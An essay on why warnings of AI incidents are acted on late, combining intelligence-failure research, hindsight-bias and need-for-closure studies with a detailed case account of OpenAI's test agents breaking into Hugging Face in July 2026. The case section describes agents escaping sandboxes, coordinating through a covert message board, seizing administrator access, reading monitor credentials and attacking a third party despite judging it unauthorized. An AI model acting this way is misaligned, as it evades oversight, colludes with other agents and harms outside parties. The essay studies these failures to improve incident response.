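# Why Early Warnings of AI Incidents Are Acted On Late: Psychological and Institutional Causes, and Remedies

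## From a first sign to a decision to act

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use causes harm or breaks the limits set for it. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) is narrower, limiting "incident" to actual harm and using "AI hazard" for a potential danger. It counts harms to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities and the environment, according to the wording reproduced on the blog beSpacific. The wider definition is more useful for studying late responses because the first sign anyone could have acted on is often a broken limit that has not yet hurt anyone. It also covers cases like the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, regardless of how much damage was done.

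An early warning is a sign or report of a developing incident that reaches someone while people can still prevent or reduce the incident. A log entry that nobody has read is a sign but not yet a warning. Proctor (2024) adds that when national intelligence services warn of a threat, their purpose is to prompt and enable a response. The response lag is the time from the first recorded warning to the first action that could have stopped the incident.

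Most of the theory about what lengthens this lag comes from research on surprise attacks, because wars leave archives and commissions of inquiry. Research on AI incidents has less evidence to draw on. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on which signs best indicate that an AI system is escaping human control, and no clear threshold at which such an event should trigger an emergency response.

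### The steps, and how to time them

An early warning leads to action in six steps: a sign appears, someone notices it, that person reports it, someone assesses the report, someone with authority decides, and action follows. A warning can stall at any step.

Testing can miss the first sign of danger from an AI model because, as Somani and colleagues point out, models may behave differently under test than in use. What people notice also depends on where they already look. *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"* (Bar, 2025) describes a "streetlight effect", in which an intelligence service asks for information on the threats it knows, receives it, and becomes more confident that those are the threats. Someone who does notice a sign then has to tell others. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) quotes the American warning specialist Cynthia Grabo, who wrote that "warning that exists only in the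 mind of the analyst is useless." People keep quiet for ordinary reasons, such as assuming that someone else is handling the problem or wanting to be certain first.

Assessment goes wrong when the assessor misclassifies the danger. Britain's 2018 national risk assessment, in Ikani's account, scored the impact of pandemic influenza at five out of five and that of newly identified infectious diseases at three, and the country had planned for flu when COVID-19 came. Assessment also goes wrong when no single assessor has all the information. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to the Hoover Institution's *Strategic Surprise* (2026), legal and cultural barriers kept foreign intelligence agencies and domestic police from sharing what they had in time. At the decision step, the person with authority may never hear the warning, may not believe it, or may believe it and do nothing.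 Action can also start too late. Ikani draws on the political scientist James Wirtz's idea that warnings have diminishing returns, because defences take time to mount and, past a certain point, each further warning helps less.

An invented case shows how to measure all this. A retailer lets an AI agent pay refunds of up to €200.

| Step | What happens | Days since the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 2 March: the agent pays out €340 and the payment system logs it | – |
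| Noticing | 5 March: a clerk sees the entry and writes it in the shift record | 3 |
| Report | 6 March: the clerk sends it to the engineers | 1 |
| Assessment | 12 March: an engineer concludes that customers can talk the agent past its limit | 6 |
| Decision | 19 March: the head of payments orders a suspension | 7 |
| Action | 20 March: the engineers switch the agent off | 1 |

On 16 March word of the trick spreads among customers and the shop loses €90,000. The response lag is 15 days, from 5 March, when the sign first reached a person and left a record, to 20 March. The three days before 5 March are a delay in detection, which is worth counting separately. If the engineer had asked for more logs on 12 March, that would not have ended the response lag, because more logs could not have stopped a refund.

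Timing each step also changes who looks responsible. Suppose the engineer's conclusion lay in a queue until 17 March, when the head of payments first read it. The head then took two days to decide, which is slow, but the money had already gone on 16 March. If better monitoring had caught the first payment on 2 March, every step would have happened three days earlier, but the switch-off would still have come too late, on 17 March. If someone had read the clerk's report on the day it came, the switch-off would have happened on 14 March, in time to save the money.

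Real lags can be much longer. In 2014 Dutch intelligence got inside the network of Cozy Bear, a hacking group linked to Russia's intelligence agencies, and in 2015 it told the US National Security Agency what it had found. By that summer the FBI knew the group was inside the computers of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the governing body of the Democratic Party. In September an FBI agent called the DNC's switchboard, and the operator transferred the call to a general help desk. An employee who later spoke to the agent doubted that the caller was from the FBI and wrote an unalarming memo. A second, stronger warning, that a DNC computer was sending information back to Russia, did not reach the leadership. Full cooperation began in June 2016, nine months after the first call, and in July WikiLeaks published 20,000 emails. Ikani rates the detection a full success and the communication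 a significant failure.

### From missing information to misjudged information

*Strategic Surprise* (Barnea, 2025) recounts that researchers at first attributed surprise attacks to a shortage of information. *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962), a study of the Japanese attack of December 1941, did the most to change this view. American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes, and Washington knew that war was close, but not the date or the target. Wohlstetter explains this by distinguishing signals, the pieces of evidence that point to the coming event, from noise, the material that is irrelevant or points somewhere else. American intelligence had the signals, but it had far more noise. In the refund case, the €340 payment is one line among thousands in the log until 16 March, after which it is obvious to anyone who looks.

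In a foreword excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling called Pearl Harbor "a supremely ordinary blunder" by a remarkably well-informed government.

Barnea writes that reliable warning intelligence was available before the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, the Chinese attack in Korea in 1950 and the Arab attack on Israel in 1973, but its readers misinterpreted it. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that the major failures come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who "often hear but dismiss correct estimates", and much less from analysts who overlook data. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* cites Borer, Twining and Burkett, who similarly found that US intelligence produced unambiguous warning of the Korean War, the 1968 Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion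 of Afghanistan, but that the presidents of the day were pursuing other policies and largely failed to recognise it.

If noise is the problem, an organisation needs better filters and more analysts, but if Betts is right, the person who receives the clearer warning still won't accept it.

A review of Betts's later book, *Strategic Military Surprise/Surprise Attack*, describes two ways leaders fail to accept a warning: they may be unwilling to believe the intelligence, or unwilling to react to it quickly enough. Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 is mostly a case of disbelief. The foreign ministers of Poland and Sweden had warned their EU colleagues for months, and the EU's consulate in Crimea reported troop movements in January and February. By Ikani's account, the message reached the right officials, who discounted it because it came from known "Russia hawks". The White House's response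 to Russian interference in 2016 is closer to the second failure. The administration took the intelligence seriously and warned Moscow, but a Senate committee later found that officials had "debated courses of action without truly taking one".

Disbelief and hesitation are hard to separate in practice, because people who would lose something by acting have a motive to doubt the warning. Italy, Germany, Greece and Cyprus, all with strong ties to Russia, were among those that long resisted the warnings about Ukraine. The record can still help tell the two apart, since someone who believes a warning but hesitates tends to leave behind option papers and records of meetings, while someone who disbelieves it leaves very little. The distinction matters because more evidence may help with disbelief but does nothing for a group that is already convinced and cannot decide what to do.

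Harm also does not prove that either failure took place. In early 2022 the Biden administration received and accepted detailed warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine. Russia still invaded, but Ikani counts the warning as a success.

### Judging a late response after the fact

Anyone who reconstructs a warning after an incident already knows the outcome. This can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes it as an inability to recapture the uncertainty that came before the event.

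*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiments. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence stating one of the outcomes as fact, which was false for three of the four groups. Among the English-speaking students, those given no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, and those told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. In all 24 such comparisons across the passages and endings, students who were told an outcome gave it a higher probability than those given no ending, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

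The endings also changed which facts looked important. Students rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. The statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 5.78 among readers who believed the British had won, 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had, and 4.28 among those given no ending. These ratings illustrate Wohlstetter's point that knowing the outcome separates the signals from the noise.

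Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the ending, and the gap was still 9.2 points. In a third, students had to guess how others who had not known the ending had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points. An investigator asking what a manager should have seen faces the same task. A related study found that people also misremembered their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, participants estimated the chances of various events. Weeks or months later, if they believed an event had happened, they recalled giving it higher odds than they really had.

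Replications disagree about the size of the effect. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in a preregistered replication also called *Hindsight Bias*, ran the same experiment on 431 Brazilians and found no difference on the main test, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all comparisons. But Roese and Vohs count more than 800 papers on the bias, on subjects as varied as labour disputes and medical diagnosis. The bias is well enough supported to guard against, but nobody should treat ten points as a standard correction. Fischhoff also allows that people can learn something real from an outcome. An investigator may learn from an incident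 that a safeguard was weaker than everyone thought, but should not then assume that people could have known this beforehand.

Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but suggests that helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might reduce it.

Selection bias is a separate problem that better memory would not fix. Inquiries follow disasters and rarely examine warnings that were heeded or wrong, so the records available to researchers mostly contain warnings that were right but ignored. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, notes in its introduction to an interview with Betts that thwarted attacks far outnumber successful ones but attract less attention. A successful warning can also look like a mistake. If analysts predict an attack and the attacker calls it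 off because surprise is lost, the prediction turns out false and the analysts lose credibility.

Betts retells a story about a researcher who served in the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year worried colleagues predicted war, and every year the researcher denied it. The researcher said, "I was only wrong twice." Missing two world wars is a terrible record, but in most years the colleagues were wrong. A historian who read only the files for 1914 and 1939 would not see those false alarms.

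The same difficulty affects the Israeli historian Azar Gat's claim that every attempt to open a war with a surprise attack in the twentieth century, about a dozen in all, succeeded. His count leaves out attacks that were abandoned because the attacker had lost surprise. Gat adds that a warning can be partly effective, since even in 1973 a partial warning led Israel to increase its tanks on the Golan Heights from 77 to 177. Barnea's article, a reply to Gat, offers counterexamples, including a Mossad warning, a year ahead, that the Shah of Iran would fall. But Bar lists Israel among the countries whose intelligence services the Iranian revolution took by surprise, so there is disagreement even about which warnings succeeded. Some industries partly make up for such missing cases by collecting reports of near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. *Designing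 Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries for lessons that could be applied to AI.

A warning followed by a disaster is therefore not enough to show that someone responded too late. The charge has to rest on records from the time showing who had received which message, when, and in what words. The accuser should also count the other warnings that reached the same person in the same months, and how many of them came to nothing. The person must also have had an available action that was within their authority, early enough to matter, and reasonable given what they knew then. In the refund case, the engineers' six-day delay may meet this standard, depending on what else was in their queue, but the head of payments' two-day delay does not, because the loss had already occurred.

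Fischhoff's design suggests a practical check, in which assessors who do not know the case read the file with its ending removed, mixed in with files on similar warnings that led nowhere. If they pick it out as urgent, the people who received it at the time bear some responsibility. If they can't, the fault more likely lies in how the organisation collects and sorts its warnings. Fischhoff calls it "both unfair and self-defeating" to punish people for erring in a fallible system without changing the system.

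## What OpenAI knew before its models broke into Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full capabilities. The agents were supposed to stay in sandboxes, which are isolated computers with no open route to the internet. They got out, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tasks, and searched for them there. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

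The fullest source on what people did is OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, which includes a timeline, to the minute, in UTC. Outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike worked on the response, but the report is still a company's account of its own failure. The dates are probably right, though OpenAI chose which events to include.

### Three warnings before the breach

The trouble began in training, well before the July tests. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file left a note asking other agents to upload it. The note was on Artifactory, an internal server from which agents download software packages. Other agents found it and left their own notes, turning the server into what OpenAI calls a message board, although most of these agents should have been working separately. On 26 May agents used the server to reach the internet from tasks that were supposed to be offline. Around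 the same time, OpenAI writes, "an internal team" saw an agent using the message board and some cases of forbidden internet access.

OpenAI does not name this team, give the exact day or say whom the team told. Agents went on using the server to exchange messages and reach outside addresses through June, so any action the team took did not stop them. The leaders who ran the response in July did not know about the message board. Metz and Stone wrote in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew of the internet access as early as late May, which is true if one team's knowledge counts as the company's.

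According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" experimental model on 11 June, about two weeks after the sighting in May. This model, which later did most of the damage at Hugging Face, trained with access to the same server and the messages on it. OpenAI found afterwards that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. If someone had closed the message board in May, the model might have had less practice at such communication.

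The second warning came on Saturday 27 June, when a security monitoring tool raised an alert because something in the research network was scanning other machines. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop.

The on-call staff had found the two most important facts but seem to have missed a third, that the agents had taken administrator control of the server the evening before. OpenAI reports that responders found evidence of this only on 5 July, so the on-call staff may have thought they were looking at odd behaviour on a server the company still controlled. Eight days later, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the staff's finding about the message board, so it had either not reached them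 or reached them in a form that did not make its importance clear.

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the server and brought it down. After another alert on 5 July, responders found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised, and they opened a security incident at 19:50. From then on they did well by the usual standards of computer security. They took the server offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 the next morning. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, and on 7 July OpenAI restarted the hacking tests.

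The repairs held for less than two days. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, but at 00:06 on 8 July an agent was on the internet again. By 16:01 the agents had a new message board. The rebuild had wiped the old board as a side effect. The agents that set up the new board ran on the model that had trained while the old board existed.

Leaders who see only a hijacked server will repair it. If OpenAI's leaders had known that agents in separate runs were leaving each other messages and sharing ways around their limits, they would have had a reason to examine the model before restarting, since repairing a server doesn't change what a model has learned. Even afterwards, OpenAI was slow to see the problem as one with the model. It writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident "primarily as a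 security issue".

### From the breach to the shutdown

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that were already exposed online and shared them on the message board. At 04:38 on 11 July agents obtained internal secrets from a Hugging Face server, and at 16:07 they ran their first command on one. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI reports no alert from its own systems during that period.

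Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July it disclosed an attack "by an autonomous AI agent" but, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, did not know who was responsible. The disclosure could have been a fourth warning for OpenAI, in time to protect its own network, where agents were still at work. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

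At 12:03 on 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory's access rights. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them during its own response. This linked the activity in OpenAI's systems to the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI disclosed the link publicly on 21 July.

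| Warning | Who had it | Time to the breach on 11 July | Time to the shutdown on 19 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: team sees messages and internet access | An internal team | 46 days | 54 days |
| 27 June: network scanning alert | On-call staff | 14 days | 22 days |
| 5 July: hijacked server | Incident responders and their leaders | 6 days | 14 days |
| 16 July: Hugging Face's disclosure | OpenAI, by 17 July | Came 5 days after | 3 days |
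| 19 July: access-rights alert | Security responders | Came 8 days after | 5½ hours |

The response lag is 54 days if it runs from the sighting in May to the shutdown. It could instead end with the repairs of 5 July, which cut the agents off for a while, making it 40 days. But OpenAI put the same model back to work two days later, so the longer figure seems fairer. That figure assumes that the team wrote something down at the time of the May sighting. If it didn't, the lag starts on 27 June and is 22 days.

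OpenAI's decision to restart the hacking tests on 7 July may have been its most damaging. Stopping a run on 27 June would have meant interrupting work in progress. After the outage the tests were already down, and OpenAI only had to leave them off until someone had worked out what the agents had been doing.

The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a weekend, the second on Independence Day weekend. OpenAI does not say how many people were on duty or whether it made any difference. Hugging Face, whose own breach began on a Saturday, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a serious signal would now page a responder within minutes, "any day of the week".

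### The emails to executives

On 29 September, the New York Times journalists Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The journalists had seen the messages. According to the full story, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said no new security measures followed. Two employees also said that workers had raised concerns about testing for months, and that the company brushed their questions aside or acted on them too slowly.

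Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but recognised "a need to move faster". In the response the newspaper printed, he did not dispute the exchange.

These emails are not early warnings in the strict sense, because they described a weakness rather than a developing incident. The story gives no dates, so nobody can calculate a lag from them. But the weakness was real. Before the incident, OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the technical report, that these monitors covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work but did not run on the tests in this incident. Those tests produced plenty of reasoning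 that the monitors could have flagged. For example, one agent reasoned that it was attacking a third party and that this was "arguably unauthorized", but continued anyway.

It would help to know how many other worries reached the same executives that spring. Staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), a Reuters story published by the Deccan Chronicle. An executive who has heard such complaints for years may discount the latest one. But the two employees had complained specifically about the monitoring of tests, and an executive could have checked their complaint by asking which monitors were running.

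Outsiders had similar trouble reporting problems to OpenAI. In July researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. Stuckey later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September a report from another group, the Objective-See Foundation, sat in the official bug-reporting programme until one of the foundation's analysts contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. These cases are unrelated to the Hugging Face breach, but they also show reports stalling between the person who found a problem and the person who could fix it.

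### "Could have" and "should have"

In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". The first wording means only that the information was there, while the second is close to an admission of fault. OpenAI also wrote in the blog post that weaknesses in how it responded to early signs and escalated them contributed to the incident.

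The blog post leaves out the alert of 27 June, when on-call staff let the run continue. It goes straight from the team's sighting in late May to the incident of 5 July, so anyone who read only the post would think that a team had seen something strange and failed to pass it on. The technical report is more damaging because it says the company's own responders had traced the activity to the message board two weeks before the breach.

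Outside observers judged OpenAI more harshly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, says the company watched models escape in late May and let the evaluation run. That account merges two events, since the decision about the evaluation came a month later and other people may have made it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads the AI Futures Project, told the New York Times that the company seemed to have had "very bad security" and "sloppy model training practices", but added that other AI companies were not much better. Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked other systems.

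The case that OpenAI responded late is strongest for 27 June, when the on-call staff investigated, considered stopping the run, and could have stopped it. Even here, hindsight may make the evidence look clearer than it was at the time. The phrase "improvised message board" comes from a report that OpenAI wrote in August, when everyone knew what the board had led to, and the responders' notes from June may have been much vaguer. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts the same people had handled that month, or how many came to nothing. The test was about hacking, so an alert about hacking would have been easy to explain, and staff may have grown used to agents escaping sandboxes.

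The evidence about late May is too thin to blame anyone in particular. OpenAI was finding other misbehaviour at the time. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists incidents that OpenAI dates to 25 May, among them a model that used someone's exposed access key without permission and another that uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it. The team that saw the message board may have taken it for one more oddity. The failure in the 7 July restart was mainly one of escalation, because the leaders lacked the fact that would have changed the decision. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it, so presumably some of this was unclear in July.

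### Replaying the incident with better monitoring

OpenAI later replayed the July agents' recorded activity to test whether its expanded monitoring would have caught them. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

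The result is good evidence that the signs were in the data early enough and that a machine could pick them out. It supports the two employees' complaints about monitoring. But, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* points out, the company reconstructed the case itself and had already studied it closely. For its August reviews, OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching the same kinds of behaviour. If the newer system kept those improvements, the replay partly tested it on a case that had been used to improve it. A replay of one known incident also cannot show how often the system would flag harmless runs.

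The escape in the replay occurred on about 9 or 10 July, counting back from the breach, but according to OpenAI's own timeline, agents had reached the public internet just after midnight on 8 July. The replay does not show whether the monitors would have caught that earlier access as quickly.

More importantly, a replay tests whether a monitor would notice a sign and report it, but nobody has to decide what to do about the report. The alert of 27 June was sent two weeks before the break-in, and the people who investigated it let the run continue. Thirty hours of notice would have protected Hugging Face only if those who received the alert had acted on it differently.

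A real case from September is more informative because a person reviewed the alert. A model in training reached the live internet, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards. However, the New York Times reported that a later review had found other cases of unauthorised internet access that had gone undetected.

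### What the record leaves out

The largest gap in OpenAI's account is why people let the tests continue. OpenAI mentions the advice of 27 June in one sentence and the restart of 7 July in another, and gives no reasons for either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report has essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models and none from OpenAI's employees.

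Several explanations fit what OpenAI has published, and each calls for a different remedy. The on-call staff may have believed that the sandbox was holding, or seen the behaviour as normal for a hacking test. They may have doubted that they had the authority to stop a run, or felt pressure from a release date, as the executives' reply to the emails might suggest. The advice that stopping was "not required" sounds more like it came from people who saw no danger than from people who saw it and hesitated, but two words in a summary written two months later are weak evidence.

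The one outside investigation with access to the agents' records does not fill the gap. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and took no payment from OpenAI. They agreed with the company to cover only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Greenblatt lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation among the topics that were out of scope. Almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. It starts on the day the tests resumed, after the sighting in May, the alert in June and the outage in July, and ends before Hugging Face's disclosure.

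OpenAI wrote in August that it was still reviewing the practices that shaped its response. The Alabama attorney general's office has subpoenaed the company over the incident, and Axios reported that other state attorneys general have asked it to preserve internal documents. The notes that the on-call staff made on 27 June may therefore still become public.

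## Need for closure: settling on an answer and keeping it

Anyone investigating an ambiguous alert has to stop at some point and decide what it was. The social psychologist Arie Kruglanski studies what makes people stop earlier or later. His central idea is the need for closure, the desire for any definite answer over continued uncertainty. *Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) treats this need as both a lasting trait that varies from person to person and a temporary state that circumstances can bring on.

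### How a guess becomes a fact

The theory starts by comparing everyday belief to science. Strojny, Kossowska and Strojny (2016) explain in *When the Need for Closure Promotes Complex Cognition* that a person with a question thinks of a possible answer, looks for information that bears on it, and accepts or rejects it. Information counts as evidence only if the person already holds an if–then rule linking it to the answer. For example, a clerk who sees the €340 refund by the invented retailer's AI agent will conclude that a manager approved it if she believes that every payment over the limit needs a manager's approval, but will conclude that the software has failed if she believes that the software enforces the limit.

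The need for closure affects when this process ends. It rises when further thinking is unpleasant or has other drawbacks, for example under a deadline, in a noisy room, at the end of a long shift, or when every hour of indecision costs money. Fear of giving a wrong answer lowers it, and some people in some situations want to avoid closure altogether.

People with a high need for closure feel urgency while they have no answer, so they tend to accept the first adequate one. Kruglanski calls this seizing. It ends when a belief "turns from hesitant conjecture to a subjectively firm 'fact'". In the freezing that follows, the same need leads them to protect the answer, because giving it up would mean being uncertain again. As a result, people who have looked at less evidence can feel more sure of their conclusion.

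Strojny and colleagues describe a 1987 experiment by Mayseless and Kruglanski in which participants had to identify digits that flashed briefly on a screen. They could ask to see a digit again. Participants given a reason to avoid closure asked for more repeats than those given a reason to reach it.

Kruglanski distinguishes wanting any answer from wanting a particular one, which he calls a need for specific closure. A tired engineer with a high need for closure would be relieved to learn either that an alert was false or that it was a known kind of attack. A manager whose product ships tomorrow wants to hear only that the alert was false. More time or a quieter room might help the engineer, but the manager might just use the time to find better reasons for shipping.

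### The persuasion experiments

In 1993 Kruglanski, Webster and Klem published three experiments on how the need for closure affects persuasion. Participants acted as jurors in a lawsuit. Some received a legal analysis that pointed to a verdict, which gave them grounds for an opinion. Others received only an outline of the case and had little basis for one. To raise the need for closure, the experimenters ran a noisy computer printer in the room. The jurors then discussed the case with a partner who argued for the opposite verdict.

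The noise made jurors who had read the analysis harder to persuade, and jurors who had not read it easier to persuade. The same pattern appeared when the experimenters asked people what sort of partner they would like. Under noise, those with an opinion preferred someone they could easily win over, and those without one preferred someone persuasive.

Kruglanski's explanation is that everyone in the noisy room wanted the question settled. Jurors who already had an answer could settle it by keeping that answer and resisting their partner's arguments, which might reopen the question, while jurors without one could settle it by accepting their partner's. The same desire can therefore make a person stubborn or easily led, depending on whether they already have an answer when they hear the argument.

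However, the noise may have affected more than people's desire for closure. *Determinants of task performance and invested effort* (2008) reports that noise and time pressure reduced both effort and performance, while a high need for closure as a trait did not reduce both. This is probably because noise and deadlines also use up mental capacity. A juror too distracted to follow an argument might rely on the legal analysis if there was one, and on the partner if there wasn't, without any special desire for closure.

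A version without the noise is therefore better evidence for the motive. A study that Strojny and colleagues credit to Webster and Kruglanski's 1994 work compared people with naturally different needs for closure. Those with a high need were more confident and harder to persuade if they had full information, and less confident and easier to persuade if they did not.

Both results are interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another, and interactions take many more participants to measure than simple differences do. A replication of a related finding gives some reason for caution. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion* covers a classic study of how people's enjoyment of thinking affects their response to strong and weak arguments. When Ebersole and colleagues repeated it in 2016 with 2,365 participants, strong arguments still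 persuaded people more, but the interaction with enjoyment of thinking was not reliably different from zero. The replication tested the same sort of effect with a different trait, so it doesn't refute Kruglanski.

### When the need for closure makes people work harder

People with a high need for closure sometimes work harder than others, so it would be too simple to read the theory as saying that people under pressure are careless. *Unraveling Uncertainty* (Kossowska, Szumowska and colleagues, 2024) collects experiments that found this extra effort. In one by Roets and Van Hiel, high scorers who had to recognise obscured digits asked for more repeats, the opposite of the 1987 result. In another, participants judged which way most of the dots in a cloud were moving, and high scorers took longer, especially when correct answers earned money.

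In the most useful of these studies for designers of alert systems, participants received 25 reasoning problems. After the first six, they could press a button to declare that they had achieved their goal and stop. People with a higher need for closure put in less effort and scored worse, unless they cared a lot about the points. When the experimenters removed the button, people with a higher need for closure put in more effort and scored better.

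Kossowska and colleagues conclude that people with a high need for closure use whichever approach seems likely to give them certainty. They use a shortcut if they trust one, but search harder if none is available, if clear rules require it, or if something has shaken their confidence in their usual methods. A "resolved" button that a responder can press without giving a reason is one such shortcut.

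### Measuring the trait

Webster and Kruglanski introduced their 42-item questionnaire in *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure* (1994). It covers five aspects of the trait: preference for order, preference for predictability, discomfort with ambiguity, closed-mindedness and decisiveness. In 1997 Neuberg, Judice and West objected that it measured two separate things, decisiveness and the other four aspects together, and that it overlapped too much with an existing scale of the need for structure. Kruglanski and colleagues replied in *Psychological theory testing versus psychometric nay saying* that the overlap was to be expected because both scales were meant to measure the same construct.

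The objection about decisiveness was largely right. In *Item selection and validation of a brief, 15-item version*, Roets and Van Hiel recount their earlier finding that the decisiveness items measured people's ability to decide quickly, whereas the theory is about their need to. They replaced the seven items with six new ones, and Kruglanski's group accepted the revision as an improvement. They built the 15-item version from the answers of 1,584 people, and its scores are fairly stable. When 93 people took it twice, a month apart, their scores correlated at 0.79, compared with 0.87 for the full revised scale.

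Researchers still measure need for closure in different ways. *Motivation to comply with task rules and multitasking performance* drops both the decisiveness and the closed-mindedness items because they capture more than motivation. The 2026 paper *Need for cognitive closure predicts preference for similar others* uses a 32-item version in three of its studies and the revised 41-item scale in the fourth. A total score also can't show whether someone tends to rush to an answer (urgency) or cling to one (permanence). Pierro and Kruglanski tried to fix this in 2005 with a scale that has seven items for each tendency, according to *Psychometric Properties of the Need for Cognitive Closure Scale*.

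### Israel in October 1973

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holiday of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Israel depended on early warning to call up its reserves, and it called them up too late. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war. In *Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure* (2003), the Israeli political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski blamed the missing warning largely on the need for closure of Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, and Yona Bandman, the head of its Egyptian branch.

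Both officers relied on an assumption that Israelis later called "the conception". Egypt had lost the Sinai Peninsula to Israel in 1967 and wanted it back. According to the conception, Egypt would not go to war until it had advanced strike aircraft or missiles that could offset Israel's air force and hit targets deep inside Israel, and Syria would not go to war without Egypt. The assumption came from excellent secret sources and had once been accurate. But during 1972 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, settled on a smaller war, and Israeli military intelligence missed the change. His army would seize a strip of Sinai under the cover of its existing air defences, and Egypt would then seek the rest through diplomacy.

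In the spring of 1973, signs suggested that Egypt would attack in May. The Israeli army raised its readiness, but Zeira judged war unlikely, and no war came. The forecast raised his standing and made the conception look stronger. Analysts still interpreted everything else through it, reasoning that if Egypt lacked the aircraft, the troops massing at the Suez Canal had to be on exercise.

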